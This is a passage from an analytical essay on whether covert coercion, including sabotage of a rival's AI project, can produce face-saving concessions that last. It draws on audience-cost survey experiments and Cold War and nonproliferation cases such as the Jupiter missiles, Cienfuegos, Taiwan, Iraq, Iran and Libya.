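This is the best experimental evidence that deniability helps leaders give way. The public judged a retreat by the reason for it, and visible foreign pressure was the only reason that made the judgment harsher. If a coercing state can keep its threats hidden, the leader can give one of the reasons the public received better. The appeal to a peaceful identity is particularly similar to justifying an AI pause on safety grounds, since both present restraint as a national virtue.

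Japanese respondents were less easily persuaded in a harsher scenario. For *To war or not to war*, Nguyen Cao surveyed 1,905 Japanese voters in December 2021. They read a scenario in which China had occupied part of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu, and the Japanese government took a tough stance and then backed down. One group read no explanation for the reversal, and each of the others read a different one.

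| Government's explanation for backing down | Approval |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| China threatens economic sanctions | 22% |
| The United Nations will mediate | 35% |
| China threatens war | 36% |
| Retaking the territory would cost many lives | 38% |
| Japan will take China to an international court | 42% |

Four of the five explanations helped, but none won over a majority. The fifth, the threat of sanctions, made no significant difference. Nguyen Cao suggests that the Japanese may have felt able to cope with sanctions because they had survived Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports in 2010, or that money may have seemed trivial once China had taken territory.

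An earlier Japanese experiment by Shoko Kohama, Kai Quek and Atsushi Tago used a milder provocation, in which Japan lost no territory. According to Nguyen Cao, about 45% of respondents approved of backing down without explanation, and about 60% did when the United Nations mediated. The severity of the loss seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the excuse, although other differences between the surveys may have affected approval.

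The Japanese results also suggest that leaders may not need to hide the threat. A government that admitted it was afraid of war got 36% approval, only six points less than one that went to court. With about 320 people in each group, chance might explain the gap. In China, by contrast, yielding to American threats was the worst of the explanations tested. Perhaps the Japanese, with their strong antiwar tradition, consider avoiding a war respectable. Or perhaps people mind less when their government fears the other party to the dispute than when it gives in to pressure from a third country.

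Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, adds that when a government has publicly committed itself to standing firm, its opponent can make it easier to back down. Quek tested whether the opponent could do this by making a threat of its own, offering reassurance, or arguing that backing down is the right thing to do. In the experiments, all three reduced public disapproval of the retreat and the perceived damage to the country's reputation.

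A state that secretly sabotages an AI project could use at least two of them. Without admitting anything, it could publicly promise not to exploit any pause in other countries' AI programs, and it could praise governments that put safety first. It would have to be careful, though, because warm praise from a rival might make the opposition suspicious.

None of these experiments tests a cover story that hides the retreat itself. Respondents know that their government took a stand and abandoned it, and the explanation only affects how they judge this. A cover story that hid the retreat should protect leaders much more than a good excuse does.

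In the earlier example, the vulnerable cabinet faces an audience cost of 30 for yielding openly, but it gives in to secret pressure only if that cost is below 10, so secrecy must remove more than two-thirds of it. In Japan, the most effective explanation reduced the share of people who didn't approve from 79% to 58%, or by about a quarter. If the cabinet's audience cost fell by the same proportion, it would still be above 22, and the cabinet would refuse.

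Disapproval in a survey isn't the same as political damage, so this comparison is very rough. But it suggests that a cabinet in this position needs people not to see a surrender at all, because it can't rely on finding a good reason for one that everybody can see.

A better experiment would tell people that their government had halved a large AI project. It would vary the stated reason and whether a rival had secretly demanded the cut, then reveal the sabotage to some respondents and measure approval again. The drop in approval would show the political damage from being found out, which is only a guess in the earlier section on skepticism.

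### Colleagues, officers and companies

Most of these surveys sampled ordinary citizens, but insiders may matter more, because any insider who objects to a quiet concession can leak it.

The tanker researchers expected denials to calm elites as well, because politicians and officials care at least as much as the public about reputation and insults. Their results suggest that the effect on elites may be smaller, however. When the evidence was moderate, doubt about who was responsible accounted for the largest part of the effect, and ministers with good intelligence have less doubt. Without that part, the 14-point drop for Iran would shrink to nine or ten points, and the 21-point drop for Qatar to about eight. Denial hardly worked in the version with overwhelming evidence, which is closer to what a defense minister would read in a briefing.

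Surveys of attitudes toward denial would also miss that rival politicians, unlike the respondents, can gain from a scandal. A minister who wants the prime minister's job may privately agree that halving the project is wise and still leak that the government did it under coercion.

Sukin and Hedgecock note that cadets, like military officers in general, are more hawkish than civilians. Officers also think about deterrence, so they will worry that yielding invites another attack even if the public never hears of it. A good cover story does not answer that objection. The cabinet would have to show them that the concession served some military purpose, such as buying time to secure the computers, and the rival would not want to hear that explanation. This evidence is indirect, however, because West Point cadets are at the start of their careers and Sukin and Hedgecock asked them how to respond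 to an attack rather than whether to make a concession.

AI companies will probably care more about money than national honor. If the government limits only one company's project, that company loses customers to its competitors and has strong reason to ask why. If a rule limits all of them, each can spend less on competing with the others, and some may quietly support it. The companies would be among the first to suspect sabotage, because their engineers would be investigating the failures. But a company that announces that a foreign state breached its systems also tells its customers that its security failed. It may prefer to accept the government's safety review, particularly if the review comes with compensation.

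Public opinion matters to some extent even in autocracies. Surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015 found strong evidence that audience costs exist in China too. But Chinese leaders can control what most people hear about a failed training run, so they would presumably worry more about the party and the army than about the public.

Insiders therefore probably matter more when the cabinet decides, and the public matters more if the secret gets out. The surveys are better evidence about what would follow a leak than about the cabinet's decision.

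### Whether slowing AI is unpopular

Unlike giving up an island, slowing an AI project may not be unpopular in itself. For several years, American polls have found that many more people want AI development slowed than sped up. If voters already dislike the project, cutting it back does the cabinet little political harm, and the only embarrassing part is that a foreign government forced the cut.

A safety pause could even benefit the cabinet domestically. In the earlier example, the secure cabinet refused secret pressure because complying would have left it 10 worse off than refusing. If a safety pause were popular enough to be worth 15 to the cabinet, it would comply. It would not have cut the project in half without the pressure, because the half it gives up is worth 50.

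Popularity would also make the concession harder to reverse. Voters who welcomed a safety pause may object when the government ends it, even though nobody promised them or the rival that it would last. A tighter budget has no such supporters, so a cabinet that wants to be able to restore the program later should cite the budget. A rival that wants the cutback to last should prefer that the cabinet announce a safety pause.

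Voters who want AI to slow down in general may not want their own country to slow down while a rival doesn't. They may worry even more about a hostile country developing advanced AI first. The Japanese experiments show how much approval for backing down can depend on the circumstances. A poll would have to describe a one-sided cut to measure the relevant opinion. Surveys have generally found people in China more optimistic about AI than Americans are, so the Chinese government might get less credit for a pause.

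A reciprocal cut avoids much of this difficulty. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) describes a survey that asked Chinese respondents about hypothetical proposals for China to back down on some of its South China Sea claims. A plurality supported negotiating if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States in return. Territory is about as sensitive a subject as a pollster in China can raise. If people there will consider a trade over territory, they might well accept one over training runs, provided the other side also visibly gives something up.

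## Whether quiet concessions have lasted

Historical cases are more useful than surveys for judging whether a government will still be keeping to a concession ten years later, because surveys can measure only people's first reactions to it. Governments have several times given up weapons or bases under pressure and described the move as something other than a concession, and archives have since released enough records to show what happened afterward.

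None of these cases involves AI, and most involve secret diplomacy rather than unclaimed sabotage. The leaders who gave way had usually been told who was pressuring them and what the demands were. The cases are therefore better evidence about whether quiet concessions last than about whether sabotage can produce them.

### The Jupiter missiles

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to make a deal with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviet Union would take its missiles out of Cuba. The United States would publicly promise not to invade the island and, within four or five months, remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had publicly demanded the Jupiters' removal, so only the American agreement to it was secret.

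Khrushchev then tried to put the bargain in writing, but Robert Kennedy returned the letter. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported Kennedy's fear that such a letter might become public and ruin his career. Kennedy could offer only his word, the names of two officials who knew about the deal, and a precedent. Earlier that year, President Kennedy had promised orally to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand, and had done so. The Soviet side accepted these assurances. Framel (2023), in *Assessing Credibility*, finds that President Kennedy and Khrushchev both gave weight to private messages during the crisis, although each knew the other might be bluffing.

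To hide the missile trade, President Kennedy misled three former presidents, telling one of them, Harry Truman, that he had rejected it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). He also secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his UN ambassador, of wanting "a Munich" because Stevenson had suggested such a trade.

The official explanation for removing the missiles was modernization. Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace the Jupiters, which were obsolete and easy to destroy. This was true but incomplete, and the United States had to do more than the bargain required to make it convincing. The bargain covered only the 15 missiles in Turkey, but removing those alone would have looked suspicious, so the United States also dismantled the ones in Italy, for a total of 45. Turkey's generals were reluctant to lose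 the missiles. To win them over, the United States reversed planned cuts in military aid, promised early delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a Polaris submarine to visit the port of Izmir, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2023) published.

Hardly anyone who carried out the withdrawal knew the reason for it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told John McNaughton, the official in charge, not to ask, and McNaughton later insisted that the operation had nothing to do with the crisis. The State Department told its embassies not to help photographers, but also advised against stopping them from photographing trucks carrying missiles away, since too much "mystery" would attract attention. Anyone in Moscow could therefore check on the withdrawal fairly easily. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on April 24, 1963, according to *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to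 President Kennedy* (McNamara, 1963). The United States was slightly late, since nearly six months had passed since the promise.

The trade stayed secret for longer in the United States than abroad. Henry Kissinger found that almost everyone in the Italian leadership believed there had been a deal, and a former Turkish president, İsmet İnönü, told his parliament in 1970 that there had. In the United States, Kennedy's aides denied it until the late 1980s. Theodore Sorensen, who had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the trade out of it. By then both Kennedys, whose election chances could have suffered from exposure, had been dead for more than 20 years.

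No president put the Jupiters back, but the 1962 promise evidently did not stop Richard Nixon from considering something similar. In 1970, annoyed by Soviet construction in Cuba and looking for something to trade, he wrote on a memorandum from Kissinger that he wanted a report on ways, "covert or overt", to put missiles in Turkey. Nothing seems to have come of the request.

The Jupiters are the best-known quiet concession that lasted, but they were an easy case because the United States had little use for them. It kept its other nuclear weapons in Turkey, and about 50 were still there more than half a century later, according to National Security Archive (2019) documents. A cabinet halving its largest AI project would be giving up something it badly wanted. It might also have to give up more than the rival demanded to make its cover story believable, as Kennedy did. If it blames the budget,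 it may have to cut a few projects that the rival never objected to.

### The submarine base at Cienfuegos

The construction that annoyed Nixon was a Soviet base for missile submarines at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. The agreement that ended the Cuban missile crisis did not clearly forbid such a base. A summary prepared for the White House, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, called the agreement implicit and "never formally buttoned down".

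In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger describes telling Dobrynin on September 25, 1970, that American officials had deliberately sounded unsure in public whether there was a base, so that the Soviet Union could withdraw without a confrontation. In private, Kissinger had no doubt that there was one. He said the United States would treat the affair as a training exercise if the ships left, especially the submarine tender, which supplies and repairs submarines, but would take whatever measures were necessary if they stayed.

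The tender left Cienfuegos on October 10. Three days later the Soviet news agency TASS denied any intention of building a base, and the Pentagon announced that the Soviet Union was probably not building one. The Soviet pretense worked, largely because the Americans helped, although Schelling thought a government forced to stop something would struggle to pretend it had never planned to do it.

The coercing state has its own voters, and the Nixon administration was prepared to protect the Soviets' reputation only until doing so threatened its own. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for October 13, Kissinger told senior officials that Nixon did not want to boast of forcing the Soviets to back down, but also wanted no stories suggesting that the base had been a false alarm. If the story leaked again, Nixon would leak the whole sequence of events.

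The deal's vague terms made it easy to reach but also easy to test. Haig's *Soviet Submarine Tenders in Cuban Waters* (1971) lists where the tenders went next. One was in the Cuban port of Mariel by October 15, two days after the TASS denial. After calls at three more ports, a tender was back in Cienfuegos from December 21 to 27. Kissinger noted in a later memorandum that the mooring buoys, submarine net and shore buildings were still in place, and that a tender could do nearly the same work by meeting submarines at sea. Time suggested that the crisis had only been postponed.

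The two governments also disagreed about the terms of their understanding. When Kissinger gave Dobrynin a list of what would count as a base, Dobrynin refused to accept it formally because it put no matching limits on the United States. He insisted on the right to occasional visits. Kissinger replied that he could not consider a tender's stay of over a month a courtesy call. In May 1971, after TASS announced that a submarine and a support ship would visit Cuba, Kissinger complained again. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Dobrynin answered that the Soviet military had been "outraged" at the understanding and expected any limit to lead to more demands.

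A cabinet limiting its AI program should expect the same trouble with insiders. The Soviet public could not object to a concession it knew nothing about, but the admirals knew all about it and kept testing its limits. Dobrynin may have exaggerated their anger to discourage further complaints, but the navy's movements suggest that the anger was real.

The most serious test came in the spring of 1972. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council* (1972) records that a Soviet ballistic missile submarine was in Cuba's Bay of Nipe from April 29 to May 6, along with a tender. No such submarine had ever visited a port outside the Soviet Union. A year earlier, Dobrynin had assured Kissinger that Cuba could not service submarines carrying offensive weapons, and the chronology does not establish whether the tender serviced this one. Nixon was about to attend a summit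 in Moscow, so he had good reason not to make an issue of it.

Even so, the main limit held, and Cienfuegos never became a permanent base for missile submarines. American reconnaissance could see the port and American warships could reach it, so the Soviet Union had little hope of building a base there unnoticed. It probably also came to need the base less, since the submarines it introduced in the 1970s carried missiles that could reach the United States from much closer to Soviet waters. Visits to Cuba have continued. TWZ's *U.S. and Russian Nuclear Submarines Visit Cuba at the Same Time* (2024) reported that the nuclear-powered submarine *Kazan* had docked in Havana that June.

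The Soviet navy had to sail a large ship into a harbor to test the understanding, whereas a government could test a limit on AI training much less visibly, by changing what it uses its chips for.

### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan is a more worrying precedent, because its government still wanted a nuclear weapons capability after promising to give it up. In 1972 the CIA concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device. Taiwan faced a hostile China, and the United States, which protected it, was becoming friendlier with Beijing. Taiwan had bought a Canadian research reactor of the type that produced the fuel for India's first nuclear test.

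*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified cables to trace American efforts to keep Taiwan from building nuclear weapons. American officials were most concerned about reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Taiwan gave them a series of assurances, but they kept finding new reasons to ask for more.

| Year | What Taiwan promised | What the United States found next |
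|---|---|---|
| 1973 | To drop plans for a reprocessing plant | Talks with European firms about reprocessing, in 1976 |
| 1976 | To do nothing related to reprocessing | A concealed exit from the reactor's fuel pond and contacts with a Dutch firm, in January 1977 |
| 1977 | To shut down the reactor and redirect its research | Signs of a secret uranium enrichment program, in 1978 |
| 1978 | Never to develop a nuclear device | A new facility for handling radioactive fuel, in 1988 |
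| 1988 | To dismantle the facility and close the reactor | No known revival |

The pressure was mostly secret, although *The Washington Post* reported in August 1976 on the suspected reprocessing. The following month Taiwan's cabinet publicly declared that it had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons. It presented this as a statement of policy and did not mention the American protest that had prompted it.

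In 1977 the United States went much further, demanding that the reactor be shut down and the whole research institute turn to producing electricity. The State Department even sent its embassy a draft of Premier Chiang Ching-kuo's reply. Chiang gave in that April. According to documents described by the Taipei Times (2007), President Carter's national security adviser reported that a heavy water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material had closed. But in 1978 an American team found signs of enrichment, and Chiang had to make another promise. He complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

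Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, suggests that secrecy may have helped, because it gave Chiang less reason to worry about public opinion. This supports the case for face-saving compliance only weakly, since Burr also points out that Chiang was an autocrat who could decide nuclear questions without much regard for the public. If secrecy made it easier for Chiang to promise, it presumably also made it easier for the scientists and officers under him to continue their work. American officials suspected that some of them wanted a weapon regardless of what their leaders had agreed to.

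The final round began in January 1988, when Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the research institute, disappeared with his family while on vacation. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* explains that Chang had been passing information to the CIA and had defected to the United States. American officials soon inspected the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room where technicians can separate plutonium, though Taiwan had not yet separated any. They insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the reactor, which must have restarted sometime after 1977.

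The earlier promises did have some value. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* argues that the constraints from the 1970s proved essential in the 1980s. The United States had sought to ship the reactor's used fuel out of the country, and it monitored Taiwan's scientists by working with them on permitted research. Taiwan could still try again, but it was further from a bomb, and a CIA informant held a senior position in its program.

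This history is discouraging for a state that wants to coerce a rival into quietly limiting its AI program. The United States needed 15 years, several teams of inspectors and a spy to make a quiet concession last, even though the other party was a small ally that depended on it for protection and arms. Two AI superpowers would have no such leverage over each other, and neither could send the other's leader a draft of the concession it wanted him to make.

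### Iraq's weapons and the cost of having no proof

Some governments have honored a hidden concession and gained nothing because nobody believed them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council publicly ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq would remain under severe sanctions until it complied.

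Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991, as inspectors began to arrive, it secretly destroyed most of what it had hidden. This removed both the evidence that its declarations had been false and the evidence that the weapons were gone. In 1992 Iraq admitted to part of the secret destruction and said it had few records to prove it. Until 1995 it continued to deny ever having made biological weapons.

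In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons on his orders. He was largely right, but Iraq had been lying to the inspectors for four years, so they had reason to doubt him. They dug up and counted missile fragments, and eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. They could not do the same for chemical and biological agents that Iraq had poured into the ground.

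The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, largely on the grounds that the weapons still existed. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for them afterward, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and that it had found no sign that Iraq had resumed making them. So the concession had lasted for 12 years, but Iraq had still suffered sanctions and an invasion.

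Saddam was partly responsible for the disbelief. The survey group concluded that he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, so he could not fully convince the Americans that he had none. A leader who yields quietly often has a similar problem with two audiences. The cabinet in the hypothetical case wants its rival to believe that the AI project is half its former size, but it may not want its own generals or a third country to believe it.

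The survey group also thought that Saddam meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. If so, the pressure was working, and the governments applying it did not know that. They might have settled for monitoring Iraq's factories if they had known how little of the arsenal was left, though some American officials wanted to remove Saddam in any case.

A government could easily repeat Iraq's mistake with AI, because if it quietly deletes its most advanced model, it will have about as little proof as Iraq had. It would do better to have someone the rival trusts watch the deletion, even if it doesn't plan to tell the rival until later.

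### The weapons program Iran never admitted

Iran's halt in 2003 is the closest of these cases to a pure quiet concession. Iran was under heavy pressure. An opposition group had revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, IAEA inspectors were asking awkward questions, and the American army had just overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq. In October 2003 Iran publicly agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment and accept stricter inspections. Around the same time it stopped an organized effort to design a nuclear weapon, but it didn't announce this because it denied ever having had such a program.

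American intelligence agencies took about four years to conclude that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. As late as 2005 they were highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. In December 2007 they published the main conclusions of a new estimate. They now had high confidence that Iran had halted the program in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international pressure, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted by the middle of 2007. Press reports said the evidence included intercepted notes in which Iranian officers complained about the decision.

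The IAEA reached a similar conclusion in December 2015. It found that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities after that, but it found no credible signs of such work after 2009. It judged that Iran had not gone beyond studying feasibility and acquiring certain technical skills. Iran still denied that it had ever wanted a weapon.

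A state can take a long time to detect a rival's concession, just as it can with cheating. From 2003 to 2007 Iran was complying with what may have been the most important American demand, but the United States kept adding sanctions because it believed the program was still active. If the rival in the hypothetical case is as slow to notice, it may sabotage the AI project several more times after the cabinet has given in.

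Iran's decisions in 2003 also allow a rare comparison, because the same government made an open concession and a hidden one within a few months. Iran abandoned the open one first, resuming uranium conversion in August 2005 and enrichment in early 2006. The hidden one, a halt to its weapons program, seems to have lasted much longer. In March 2025 American intelligence still judged that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not reauthorized the program, although Israel said three months later that secret work had resumed.

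Iran's case fits the argument that humiliation can make an open concession fragile. The suspension of enrichment became a national grievance, and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who became president in August 2005, won support by defying it. No politician could campaign in the same way to restart the weapons program, because Iran's official position was that it had never had one.

A less flattering explanation is that the hidden concession may have held back Iran's program less than the open one did, so Iran had less reason to break it. Producing the uranium is the hardest part of making a bomb, and designing the weapon takes less time. Iran also kept the ability to resume design work. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of the program's records from a Tehran warehouse. It held many instructions for making a nuclear weapon, which Iran would not have needed to store if it had lost all interest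 in having one. An AI program that stopped its riskiest experiments but kept buying chips and training engineers would be in much the same position.

### Two cases that were not quiet

Libya disarmed publicly and gave a face-saving explanation. Muammar al-Gadhafi's government had been under sanctions for years and opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. That October the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya stopped and searched. On December 19 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs of its own free will. Few people believed the decision was entirely free, but the American and British governments praised it warmly and did not insist on calling it a surrender.

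Libya's concession lasted because most of its nuclear equipment soon left the country, which made the decision hard to reverse. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew documents and some of the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. A ship took most of the rest in March, and IAEA inspectors checked what remained. In late 2009 Libya, unhappy with what it had got in return, tried to use its remaining leverage by holding up the last shipment of highly enriched uranium for about a month before letting it go.

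The nuclear equipment that Libya sent to Tennessee caused no later surprises, but the chemical weapons it was supposed to destroy at home did. In 2011, after rebels overthrew Gadhafi, the new government found a stock of chemical shells that he had never declared.

The strikes on Iran were public and came with little face-saving explanation. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025, and nine days later the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The damage was severe, but Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

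In November 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was not enriching uranium anywhere because its plants had been attacked, but that it would not give up its right to enrich. Iran kept to that position in the talks before the war of 2026.

The 2025 strikes did not coerce Iran in the sense used here, because they destroyed its means of enriching uranium without ending its desire to do so. Secret pressure would not necessarily have worked better. The sabotage at Natanz had not stopped Iran from enriching, and by 2025 its leaders had spent two decades telling their public that enrichment was a matter of national dignity.

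### Why some lasted

The table sets out how public each case was and what became of it.

| Case | Pressure | Public explanation | Did the concession last? | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiters, 1963 | Public demand, secret deal | Modernization | Yes | Memoirs and archives |
| Cienfuegos, 1970 | Private warning, some publicity | There was never a base | Mostly, with repeated tests | Aerial photographs and ship tracking |
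| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Secret diplomacy, partly leaked | Research was peaceful | No | Inspectors and an informant |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Secret diplomacy after a defection | Very little | Yes, as far as is known | Declassified records and the defector |
| Iraq, 1991 | Public UN demand | None at first | Yes, but few believed it | A defector, then a postwar search |
| Iran, 2003 | Public exposure and fear of war | There was never a program | Apparently, for the organized program | Intelligence and the IAEA |
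| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions and secret talks | A free choice | Yes for nuclear equipment | Inspectors, then a new government |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Open bombing | None, since it conceded nothing | No concession to keep | The strikes were public |

Some concessions may have lasted longer than others because the target dismantled what it had given up, because outsiders could check that it had complied, because the coercing state kept enough leverage to punish a reversal, or because the target no longer wanted what it had given up.

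| Case | Dismantled | Outsiders could check | Continuing leverage | Target still wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiters, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
| Cienfuegos, 1970 | Ships left, moorings stayed | Yes | Yes | Less over time |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably less |
| Iraq, 1991 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iran, 2003 | Partly | Hardly | Yes | Unclear |
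| Libya, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Concessions have lasted in every case where the target physically got rid of what it conceded. The one clear failure, Taiwan's in the 1970s, consisted mostly of promises and closures that Taiwan could reverse. But dismantling may be only part of the reason the others lasted, because governments are much more willing to destroy things they no longer want. The United States no longer wanted its Jupiter missiles, for example, and probably would not have redeployed them even if it had only put them in storage.

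Iraq is the best evidence that dismantling matters by itself, because Saddam apparently wanted his weapons back. But sanctions would also have made rebuilding them difficult and dangerous, so it is impossible to separate the effect of lacking the weapons from that of the continuing pressure.

Taiwan still cheated under inspection, but inspection kept the detection lag short enough that Taiwan gained little from each attempt, and American leverage meant it had a lot to lose if caught. Inspection would have been of little use without that leverage, and the United States could not have used its leverage against violations it didn't know about.

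The 1988 settlement is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. Taiwan closed its reactor and dismantled the hot cell, but Chiang Ching-kuo also died that January. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, gave the Americans a written promise and went on to lead Taiwan's transition to democracy. The settlement may have lasted because of the dismantling, or because the new government had less interest in a bomb and more to lose from a quarrel with Washington.

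The most important difference between the concessions that lasted and those that didn't is probably whether the target still wanted what it gave up, though seven concessions are far too few to prove this. It is also the difference a coercing state can do least to change. Kennedy gave up missiles he was happy to lose, and the Soviet navy found other ways to threaten American cities. A government that believes superintelligence will decide its survival will still want it after a concession, and a rival's sabotage may strengthen that desire. Its position would be closest to Taiwan's in the 1970s, but it would have no protector to answer to and could restart its program much faster than a reactor can be restarted.

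Secrecy does not clearly explain which concessions lasted. Some quiet ones lasted and others did not, and the same is true of the open promises made by Iran and Libya. Hiding the reason for a concession may have done less harm than hiding the act itself. Moscow could watch the Jupiter missiles leave even though the reason was kept secret, while Iraq destroyed its weapons where no outsider could observe it.

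### Concessions nobody has heard of

This record leaves out every concession that stayed secret, and there is no good way to estimate how many there are. Vićić and colleagues suspect that most clandestine operations of the kind they model will never come to light. They also cite peacetime Soviet sabotage of bridges and other infrastructure, which was designed to look like accidents. If any of it made a government drop a plan, the officials who dropped it may never have learned that the damage was deliberate.

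Even a fairly well-known episode can receive little study when it ends quietly. Haney (1997), in *Soccer Fields and Submarines in Cuba*, remarks that there were no great books about Cienfuegos and only a few scholarly articles, because it never became a full crisis. Although the Jupiter trade had ended the most closely studied crisis of the Cold War, it took a long time to confirm, because historians needed American officials to confess and Russian archives to open. They could at least look for a record of a meeting between two people. Unclaimed sabotage might involve no meeting, and the only records might be a file about failed equipment in one capital and a very secret file in another.

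Quiet concessions could look much less durable than they are, because spies and inspectors look for violations and so reversals are more likely to come to light. Suppose governments have made 100 quiet concessions, of which 60 lasted and 40 did not. If outsiders eventually learned of half the reversals but only a tenth of the concessions that lasted, historians would know of 20 failures and six successes. They would put the success rate at about 23% when it was 60%.

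The error can also go the other way, because an undetected reversal looks like a success. Going by the public record at the end of 1987, Taiwan had renounced nuclear weapons in 1976 and had apparently kept its word for 11 years. It had in fact resumed weapons work in secret, which became public after Colonel Chang defected to the United States in January 1988.
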